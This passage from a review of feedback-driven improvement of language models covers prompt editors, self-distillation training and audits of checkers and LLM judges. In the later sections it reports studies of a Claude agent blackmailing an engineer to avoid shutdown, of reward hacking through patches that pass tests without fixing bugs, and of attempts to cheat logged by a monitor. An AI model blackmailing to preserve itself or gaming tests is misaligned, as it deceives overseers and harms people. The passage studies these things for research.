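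The edits may still have been generally useful. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent replace a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

Sometimes the system gives the editor a failure category instead of a task. When the goal was "solve empty patches" (cases where the agent submits no code change), 8 of 25 attempts produced a working agent with fewer such failures, compared with 22 of 101 other attempts. For a goal about running out of context, the figures were 6 of 34 and 26 of 206. After adjustment for which agents were eligible for each goal, the differences were 10 and 3 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant.

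Even so, the best agent in the main SWE-bench run reached 50 per cent. He simulated this run with edits whose true effects varied at random around zero. It used the real system's rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, along with the edit failure rate, measurement noise and spread of effects estimated from the logs. In 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 51 per cent, and 90 per cent of runs ended between 37 and 65 per cent.

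One version of the real system always edited the latest working agent, regardless of its score. The best score this version reached in 80 iterations was only 23 per cent, close to the 24 per cent in the simulation. Selection among undirected edits is therefore enough to produce the observed rise, but this may not be the true explanation, because the simulation's settings came from the same runs.

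### Changing which failure the editor sees

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a failure affects the code only through a general proposal. In He's own experiments, the editor sees the failed question, the model's response and the correct answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions, and also edited those instructions. In the first study, 27 revisions of the original instructions repaired the failure the editor was shown 51.9 per cent of the time and the other failures 27.4 per cent of the time, so the feedback clearly directed the edit in this setting.

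The second study kept the target failure fixed and varied what the editor read. It added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing short Python programs. The table shows how often the revision corrected the target failure, averaged over edits to the whole text or code and edits to only one part of it.

| Failure shown to the editor | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Tool-using agent |
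|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| Another from the same category | 44% | 25% | 36% |
| One from a different category | 29% | 27% | 11% |

For Qwen3-4B, showing the target failure instead of another from the same category raised the repair rate by 20.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 6.7 points and was not statistically significant.

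For the tool-using agent, another failure from the same category worked as well as the target, while a failure from a different category was much less useful. The agent relied on a library of helper functions, and failures in a category usually had the same cause. For example, one faulty helper read only the first page of a customer's orders, and an editor could find the fault from any question it affected.

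Giving an editor the name of a weak category may be much less useful than giving it an example from that category. In the first study, an editor that was told only which category was weak wrote six revisions. They repaired 11.5 per cent of the failures in that category and 22.0 per cent of the failures in other categories. Six revisions are too few to measure the effect well, but there is no sign that naming the category directed the repairs towards it.

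### Why repairs broke other answers

In the first study, the revisions that repaired their targets so often also lowered the overall score by an average of 19 points. The original instructions produced 37 wrong answers and 143 right ones. The revisions repaired about 28 per cent of the wrong answers and broke about 31 per cent of the right ones, for a net change of

(0.28 × 37 − 0.31 × 143) / 180 ≈ −19 points.

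At the same repair rate, the revisions would have caused a net loss if they had broken more than about 7 per cent of the correct answers. A system that already does well has far more correct answers to break than failures to repair.

Much of the damage was to formatting. The instructions limited the reasoning to 150 words and required a final line beginning "Answer:". The editor often rewrote this line, and 58 per cent of the broken answers ran out of space, had the wrong format or lacked a final answer. Revisions that kept the line lost an average of 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26.0, although He did not assign revisions to these groups at random. With more lenient scoring and more room for each answer, the overall loss fell to about 10 points, so formatting was not the only problem.

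In the second study, He put the format rules where the editor could not change them. Qwen3-4B's revisions then broke only 5 to 7 per cent of correct answers. The two studies differed in other ways, but protecting the answer format is an easy precaution. Agrawal and colleagues showed how fragile format instructions can be by running GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-seeming additions that lower scores. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76 to 10 per cent, mainly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

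The editor can also misdiagnose a failure. One experiment used a deliberately faulty rule that made the model write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the grader required "5". In 6 of 12 diagnoses, the editor wrongly claimed that the model had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and 2 made the rule stricter. A faulty rule about rounding was easier to diagnose, and 5 of 6 revisions fixed it.

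Advice that helps on some tasks can make results worse on others. In *ClawTrace*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used an agent's traces on ten spreadsheet tasks to write a guide for later tasks, with advice on repairing failures, preserving successful behaviour and cutting wasteful steps. On 30 new tasks, the guide made results worse on 4 tasks in one run and 3 in another. Without the advice on wasteful steps, it made results worse on more tasks in both runs (13 and 5), but the size of the increase varied too much to estimate from two runs.

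### When scores rose on new tasks

Qwen3-4B's extra repairs did not carry over to new questions. Its score on held-out questions rose by about 1.5 points on average, whether the editor saw the target failure, another failure from the same category or one from a different category. All of this gain came from instructions with a planted rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. When the instructions had no planted fault, the held-out score fell slightly in every condition.

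The tool-using agent improved much more when the editor worked on the right part of the code. When He restricted each edit to the relevant helper or section of the guide, the held-out score rose by 11.2 points if the editor saw the target, 11.1 if it saw another failure from the same category, and 6.6 if it saw one from a different category. However, He chose the part to edit using knowledge of the bugs that a real editor would not have. When the editor could rewrite everything, the gains were 4.4, 4.9 and 5.1 points, so a relevant failure no longer helped more than an unrelated one. More than half of those rewrites left the agent unchanged.

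Besides the planted faults, the agent had some natural ones, such as comparing dollars with cents. On the version without planted bugs, edits restricted to the right place still raised the held-out score by 9.8 points, so planted faults are not necessary for a gain. The held-out gains appeared where many failures shared a cause that the editor could change, although He did not vary this factor on its own.

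### How the results fit together

He also ran GEPA with Qwen3-4B and compared it with a simpler loop. The loop made eight successive edits, each prompted by a randomly drawn failure, and kept an edit if the validation score did not fall. With the planted rounding rule in the instructions, GEPA raised the held-out score by 14.4 points and the simple loop raised it by 14.5. Without the rule, GEPA lowered the score by 0.3 points and the simple loop raised it by 0.4. These averages are imprecise because he ran GEPA only four times for each set of instructions, but they suggest that whether the instructions had a fixable fault mattered more than the method used to find it.

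GEPA's large gain on HotpotQA fits this pattern. The module's original prompt did not explain what the second search was for. This omission could affect almost every question, so feedback on nearly any failure could reveal it. The same reasoning may explain why wrong answers did so little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments. An optimiser does not need a puzzle's correct answer to learn that the model should try harder before answering "unknown".

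AdaMAST's results are also compatible with the experiments that swapped the feedback. Its main search experiment compared two kinds of genuine feedback, not true and false diagnoses. The nearest test to a swap was a search on MMLU-Pro that used categories from other subjects. The matching categories led to 37.8 per cent correct, compared with 33.3 and 35.6 per cent for the others, differences of fewer than two problems out of 40.

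*AdaGEPA* (2026) varied which examples GEPA's editor read on a task about tracking what a user wants in a conversation. Over ten paired runs, replacing one example in each batch with a random alternative lowered the final score by 0.83 points. Choosing the replacement deliberately scored 1.12 points higher than choosing it at random, but only about 0.3 points higher than ordinary GEPA. All the examples contained genuine feedback, so the experiment measures the value of choosing between failures, not the value of describing them correctly.

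The missing experiment is to run GEPA or AdaMAST with false or shuffled diagnoses while keeping the candidates, selection rule and budget the same. It would need a strong current model as the editor. The experiments that swapped the feedback used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or models with about four billion parameters, and a better editor might learn more from a single failure.

For now, a failure category seems most useful to an editor when its failures share a cause. If all 17 factual errors in the running example occurred because the prompt never told the model to use the fact sheet, an edit prompted by any one of them could fix most of the others. If the errors were unrelated, an edit prompted by the wrong date in the library notice might fix only that date.

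## Training experiments: from failure categories to changed weights

A rewritten prompt can supply missing instructions, but if the model lacks the skill to follow clear instructions, developers usually have to change its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They can use failures to guide this training by writing new examples for categories where the model is weak, or by using the text of the feedback to work out which parts of an answer to make more or less likely.

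### Finding the weak skills

ErrorMap and MAST sort failures by what went wrong, whereas *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's questions by the skill they require, then looks for skills at which the model does badly. It builds its tree of skills in four steps.

1. A language model labels every question with the skill needed to answer it, leaving out the question's details.
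2. A second model turns each label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups with similar labels, then splits each group again, down to single questions.
4. Working from the bottom up, a language model describes the skill that each group has in common.

The program then works down from the top of the tree, looking for groups in which the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent and the model answers 12 of the 30 questions in a group correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would do that badly only about 2 per cent of the time, so the group counts as weak. If the model answers 4 of 10 correctly, its accuracy is also 40 per cent, but a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would do that badly 17 per cent of the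 time, so the group does not count as weak.

EvalTree reports a weak group only if all its larger subgroups are weak too. When a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, it continues down the tree and might report abstract algebra instead. In the running example, EvalTree might show that most of the 17 factual errors came from tasks that required copying dates and figures from a source.

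Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on simulated results with ten planted weaknesses. The simulated model had a 0.7 probability of answering a mathematics question correctly, and each planted weakness that the question involved cut this probability by 80 per cent. On average, 71 per cent of the questions testing a weakness that EvalTree reported also tested a planted one, compared with 48 and 35 per cent for two earlier methods. The earlier methods covered more of the planted weaknesses, but their categories were much broader.

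### Training on 128 new questions

To test whether these weak spots are useful for training, Zeng and colleagues profiled Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics benchmark MATH and found nine skills with accuracy significantly below 40 per cent. For each new question, they picked one of the nine skills at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description and five benchmark questions from that skill's group. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question, then answered it in a separate request. They then trained Llama on 128 of these questions.

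For comparison, another copy of Llama trained on 128 questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from a description of mathematics in general, also with five examples. The targeted questions improved test accuracy about 2.5 times as much as these general ones. They also improved it more than questions written for weaknesses that the two earlier methods identified. EvalTree's questions again gave the best results with another model and a set of data-science programming problems.

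Every condition had the same amount of data and the same writer, so neither explains the difference. But the targeted questions were narrower in subject than the generic ones, and narrow practice might help whichever skills it covers. Adding a condition with 128 questions on skills the model already had would have tested this.

The targeted questions even did slightly better than 128 questions from the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the benchmark questions match the test more closely, but their advantage makes the result more impressive. The result may not hold for larger training sets, where a developer who wrote questions for only nine weak skills might start to neglect the others.

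A low score can also come from the evaluator. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, EvalTree found a group of requests about ethical and sensitive communication on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. A developer who generated training data to fix this apparent weakness would have trained GPT-4 to comply with toxic requests.

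### How a model can learn from its own reading of the feedback

Training on new examples uses the failure category but not the explanation of each error. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses even less of the feedback, because GRPO applies one number to the whole answer. When the library notice fails because its date is wrong, training makes every word in it less likely, including the correct address.

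*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the feedback to treat each word differently. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In SDPO, both are the same model with different prompts.

The student sees only the task and writes several answers. The teacher sees the task and the feedback on an answer, along with a correct answer from the same group if there is one. It does not write anything. Instead, SDPO computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) in the student's answer is when the feedback is in the prompt. The advantage of a token is

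log(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

Suppose that after "The library will reopen on", the student gives "3" a probability of 80 per cent and "13" a probability of 15 per cent. With the feedback in the prompt, these become 5 and 90 per cent. The advantage is about −2.8 for "3" and +1.8 for "13". For "June", which follows either way, it is close to zero. Training therefore changes the date but little else in the notice. SDPO calculates an advantage for each of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of a token that the student did not generate.

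After training, the model needs only the task. Unlike GRPO, the method also works when every answer in a group fails, provided the evaluator returns some text.

### SDPO against scalar rewards

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. However, the model was trained and scored on the same problems. The feedback during training came from a random half of each problem's private tests, and the final score used all of them. The result is good evidence that SDPO learned these problems better, but it doesn't measure improvement on new problems.

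Hübotter and colleagues did hold out questions in their experiments on science and software tool use. The evaluator in these experiments returned only right or wrong, so the teacher's only extra information was a correct answer from the same group. SDPO scored 70.2 per cent overall and GRPO scored 66.6 per cent, although GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of subject and model, including biology with both models.

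The programming experiments also varied what the teacher read. The table gives accuracy after 60 training steps.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output, such as an error message | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original answer | 44.5% |

Giving the teacher the test output as well as the correct answer raised accuracy by 5.7 points, several times the variation between training runs. This is some of the clearest evidence that the content of feedback can improve training, although a stricter control would have given the teacher error messages from other problems. Including the original answer made results worse because the teacher tended to stick to it.

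The researchers also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the advantages of all the tokens into one number per answer. It did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so part of the benefit came from the information in the feedback and part from applying it token by token.

SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback, such as an error message, because the model with that feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher. Its lead over GRPO was larger for bigger models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

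### Three times fewer attempts on nine problems

In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem at a time until it found a correct solution. They measured the discovery probability, the chance of finding at least one correct solution within a given number of attempts. On nine very hard problems, SDPO reached a 22 per cent discovery probability with about a third as many attempts as either blind resampling or a long conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt.

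That saving holds at only one point on the curve. After 2,750 attempts, the discovery probability was 53.2 per cent with SDPO, 41.5 per cent with blind resampling and 35.6 per cent with the conversation. On 19 less extreme problems, SDPO needed about 2.4 times fewer attempts to reach 67 per cent. The comparison includes only problems that at least one of the three methods could solve, and the attempt counts leave out the computation needed to update the weights.

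Even so, SDPO is one of the few feedback methods that has beaten blind resampling on hard problems over thousands of attempts. The conversation included the same kind of feedback but did worse than resampling, much as GPT-4 did on most of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles. A single round of feedback was seldom enough. On 78 per cent of the hard problems, the teacher produced no correct answers before training began. SDPO made progress by building many small corrections into the weights, whereas the conversation eventually outgrew the context window and lost its earliest feedback.

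### Training on the second attempt

Written critiques take more work to produce than error messages, so a developer may have them during training but not when people use the finished model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods for this situation. Llama 3.1 8B answers a question, a much larger Qwen model writes a critique, and Llama tries again.

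In the first method, also called self-distillation, Llama learns to produce the better second attempts from the original question alone. The advantage of a second attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts pass and all the second attempts do. GRPO would normally compare the second attempts with each other, giving them all an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first attempts gives each an advantage of 0.75, so the model can learn from them. In the second method, feedback modelling, Llama trains with ordinary rewards and also learns to predict the critique.

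The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training, without any critique in the prompt.

| Task | Before | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
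| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The column for GRPO with two attempts shows results for Llama trained with critiques but not specifically trained to work without them. On two of the three puzzles, it did no better than Llama trained without critiques, so a model can learn to use feedback without getting better at first attempts.

The gains over GRPO were much smaller in mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections. Song, Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback speeds up learning most when training and test problems are similar.

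They also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the critiques' content mattered. But the model that wrote the critiques has about 30 times as many parameters as Llama, and some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge. A developer training the strongest available model could not get that benefit, because there would be no stronger model to write the critiques.

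*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model write its own reflection on the feedback before it tries again. Training then teaches the model to produce its successful second attempts on the first try. With equal training compute, this method beat training on scalar rewards in all six combinations of task and model. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average reward rose from 0.06 to 0.87 for a Qwen model but only from 0.04 to 0.20 for an Olmo model. The gains on HotpotQA were much smaller.

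The Sokoban prompt omitted the rules of the game. A reflection could contain a rule that the model had just discovered, so part of the large gain probably came from adding information missing from the task description, as with the unstated preferences in the film experiment.

A reflection can also supply extra reward. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *RetroAgent* (2026), an agent estimates how much of a task it completed and earns a bonus if the estimate exceeds its best past success rate on that task. A shopping agent can therefore earn the bonus for finding the right item even if the purchase fails. The system beat GRPO on four benchmarks, but it also stored written lessons, so the overall gains do not measure the effect of the bonus alone.

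### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO moves the student towards a teacher that has read the feedback. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that the student may not improve even if the teacher is better. Their counterexample has three possible answers: an excellent one with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.5 and a bad one with 0. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

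| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Student after a step of SDPO's kind | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Student after a step of DistIL's kind | 14% | 54% | 32% | 0.41 |

The teacher gets a higher average reward than the student but almost never gives the mediocre answer. SDPO's advantage is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it strongly penalises any answer to which the teacher gives a very low probability. The step takes 12 percentage points of probability from the mediocre answer and moves about 8 of them to the bad one, so the student's average reward falls.

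DistIL, the proposed remedy, trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. For a small, idealised step, this moves every probability the same fraction of the way to the teacher's. In the table that fraction is a tenth, so the reward rises by about a tenth of the gap between student and teacher. The guarantee requires a teacher that really is better, which misleading feedback could prevent. It also assumes that the model can represent the step and that the situations it encounters stay the same.

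The researchers also object to how SDPO handles early choices. SDPO compares the student with the teacher one token at a time, taking the text before that token as given. But the two models can assign similar probabilities to the first line of a proof, and that line can still lead to a part where their predictions differ. DistIL therefore also penalises a token according to the average cross-entropy over the tokens after it.

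The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, using the average over four science subjects and the share of LiveCodeBench solutions that passed every test.

| Method | Science, after five hours | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 40.5% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 48.2% |

DistIL beat SDPO by 3.1 points in science, and by the same margin with an Olmo model, but by only 1.5 points in programming. Both methods beat GRPO in programming by much more than that. SDPO was also less stable. In biology, its chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right fell sharply after about 100 steps. These results suggest that the objection matters in practice, although they do not show that the fault in the counterexample caused SDPO's weaker results.

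Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also trained models on 738 mathematics problems so hard that a small Qwen model had failed all 512 attempts at each. The models trained with GRPO learned nothing, as expected. DistIL's teacher had access to a full solution, and DistIL beat the next-best method on the AIME 2025 competition by 3.8 points with one model and 1.4 with another. AIME has only 30 problems, so these margins amount to about one problem or less, but unlike the LiveCodeBench result, they were measured on held-out problems.

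### Do the gains leave the benchmark?

Held-out questions from the same subject are a fairly easy test. Hübotter and colleagues also ran their LiveCodeBench models on other benchmarks. The average of four scores, for following instructions, chat, creative writing and general knowledge, fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. The programming gains did not carry over to these skills, but neither method lowered the average much.

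Transfer matters more when a benchmark is meant to reveal a general fault. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a Claude model acts as an agent and can reach its goal unethically. For example, it can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases on average.

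The obvious fix is to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers compared this with a less direct approach, training on scenarios in which a person faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
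| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test but differed on a separate automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test's scenarios is risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

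Making training data unlike the test does not appear to be enough, as the answers also seem to need good explanations. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without this rewriting, training on advice left the rate of unethical actions at 19 per cent, hardly below where it started. The scenarios like the test did not go through the same process, so the two datasets differed in answer quality as well as subject. We therefore cannot tell from comparing them how much the broader subject adds.

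Other broad material also helped in a different set-up, where training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Earlier training can also change what a model learns from corrective examples. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had first trained on documents describing different values.

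Improvements from training against benchmarks sometimes transfer to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude search for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and excessive flattery, out of other models. For each fault, Claude proposed a method, trained a model, tested it on several public benchmarks, and tried again. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search, on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on larger models.

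Two features of the search may explain the better transfer. Each fault usually had three to five benchmarks, so a method that exploited one benchmark's peculiarities would gain little on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that lowered general ability, which ruled out crude fixes such as refusing most requests. However, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 logs of Claude's research, and the study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did continue with reinforcement learning, in environments designed to reduce harmful behaviour, and the benefit of their constitution documents lasted throughout.

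## Audits of programmatic verifiers and LLM judges

All of these methods depend on an evaluator, and a generator that learns from wrong verdicts or critiques can get worse. An audit tests the evaluator by running it on a fixed set of outputs of known quality and counting its mistakes.

### A rule checker and a judge on the same benchmark

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) studied a rule-based checker and an LLM verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that the checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the LLM verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. J, the share of the training signal that survives random errors, is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier.

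False positives matter more when the generator is less accurate. If 400 of 500 answers are right, the LLM verifier passes about 335 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so 9 per cent of its passes are mistakes. If only 100 are right, it passes about 84 right answers and 134 wrong ones, so most of its passes are mistakes. The rule checker's passes are all correct in both cases.

Other audits of rule checkers found the same pattern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were right, but on a harder set of problems they accepted only 78 per cent of the right answers. The figures Gupta and Joshi cite for general science questions are lower, at 35 to 58 per cent, presumably because right answers there vary more in wording.

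A widely quoted figure from the abstract of *TinyV* puts false negatives at over 38 per cent of the responses in a large mathematics dataset. Gupta and Joshi describe the figure as the share of 226,000 rejected responses that were right, which would be about 87,000 responses. That isn't a false-negative rate, which is the share of all right answers that the checker rejects. If the checker had also accepted a million right answers, its false-negative rate would be 8 per cent.

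LLM judges can accept answers that have no content. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the response was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. The average false-positive rate was 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, but 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for o1. These are old models. Model-based evaluators can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

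### Full stops, newlines and answers that are off by one

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes of false negatives in mathematics checkers. Xin changed reference answers in ways that cannot alter their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection is then a mistake by the checker, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. To find false positives, Xin made changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number.

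The audit covered 4,990 reference answers and four checker configurations. Two of them are settings of the same library, Math-Verify.

| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's string normaliser | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict returned (all failures) |
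| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the equivalent answers, so a published score can depend on an unreported setting. Most of the failures should be easy to fix because they come from stray characters rather than difficult mathematics.

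The three-stage checker accepted every equivalent answer that it could process. But it was also the only one to accept answers that were off by one, and its overall false-positive rate on these tests was 16.0 per cent. Because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

The acceptance rates don't predict how often a checker will reject a model's correct answers, because models don't produce these variations in the same proportions as the tests. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the four sets of tests differ somewhat. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5 and 88.3 per cent, which is still wide for programs that developers often treat as interchangeable.

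### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Software tests can accept bad outputs because they cover only some inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that an attacker got known-wrong patches past the tests on 11 of 49 sampled tasks (22.4 per cent) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Gupta and Joshi give the figure as 28.5 per cent, which comes from the first version of Rajan's study. That version counted 14 tasks, including three where the only patches that passed were the official fix or a trivial variant of it, and Rajan has since corrected the count.

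In this study, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the passing patches and the official fix on additional inputs and counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the fix on any of them. One such patch set the required security variables only for the exact file names used in the test.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. It rose to 57.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but was 32.0 per cent when that model could not see part of the official fix. It also depends on what counts as wrong, since a patch that differs from the official fix may be a valid alternative. If a patch counts as wrong only when it differs on a case described in the bug report, the rates fall to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects.

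Wrong passes are less common when nobody is trying to produce them. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. Among 1,344 passing patches on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong. No person labelled these cases, but the attack rates probably reflect what a generator could learn to exploit more than how many ordinary passes are wrong.

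Tests also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found this problem in at least 59.4 per cent of them. Adding tests can make it worse. When a language model wrote new tests to block incorrect patches, 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly failed on the official fix.

An LLM judge was a poor substitute for running those new tests. The judge predicted whether each test would block a particular wrong patch. Execution could settle 61 of its positive predictions, and 31 of those were correct. In one run, the judge classified 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

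An evaluator can also leak the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents by reinforcement learning, found that feedback from the coding environment SWE-rebench V2 included the names of hidden tests. Another environment, SWE-Gym, left the official fix in the project's version history. A generator that uses such leaks can achieve a target repair without learning how to fix bugs. Other tasks had no usable description, so failures on them provided no evidence about the model. The developers merged 305 fixes to their environments during the training run.

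### What each evaluator can report

When a program fails a valid test, the failing input proves that the program has a fault but doesn't identify the faulty line. An LLM judge can report faults that no test could find, such as a complaint letter that lacks an apology or an argument whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion, but its report is an opinion and may be wrong.

A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee about a narrower question. It certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, the checker will accept a proof of almost any claim about all whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that cannot be proved.

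Checkers for engineering models have the same limitation. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate 151 descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. A commercial checker accepted 51.16 per cent of the 604 first attempts. The language models then used error messages, such as those for unresolved names and mismatched types, to revise the rest until the checker accepted all 604.

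The experiment had no condition with fresh attempts, so it cannot show how much the messages contributed. It also did not test whether the results matched the descriptions. For example, one description specifies a blood glucose meter that warns the user when its battery runs down. A model of that meter could load without errors but lack the warning.

### A judge that looks for failing inputs

A judge that can run code can support its verdict with a test. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to do this for programming contests. It reads the problem and a program, runs its own experiments, and returns a verdict and a diagnosis. For any suspected fault other than a compilation error, it also writes a short script that prints an input meant to expose the fault. It has no access to the contest's hidden tests or a reference solution.

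Arbiter judged 900 programs, a third of them correct, and was right 87.4 per cent of the time. Rejecting every program would have scored 66.7 per cent, and the same model with tools but without the extra training scored 71.4 per cent. Arbiter also found inputs that broke about half of 1,046 faulty programs. These programs had passed their contest's standard tests, but another user had then found an input that broke them. A fallible judge can therefore catch some of the bad outputs that tests accept.

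Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses. Arbiter's failing input worked for 71.6 per cent of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3 per cent of the wrong or empty ones. A working input is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the accompanying diagnosis is correct. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a real bug, 82 per cent located the cause and 54 per cent suggested a fix.

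Deng and colleagues then compared feedback from Arbiter with feedback from an online judge, the contest's own grading system, which ran the hidden tests and returned only a verdict and a score. Two models revised faulty programs up to eight times, and the table gives the average of their best official scores out of 100.

| Feedback | Qwen3.6, Silver | Qwen3.6, Gold | Qwen3.6, hardest | GPT-OSS, Silver | GPT-OSS, Gold | GPT-OSS, hardest |
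|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
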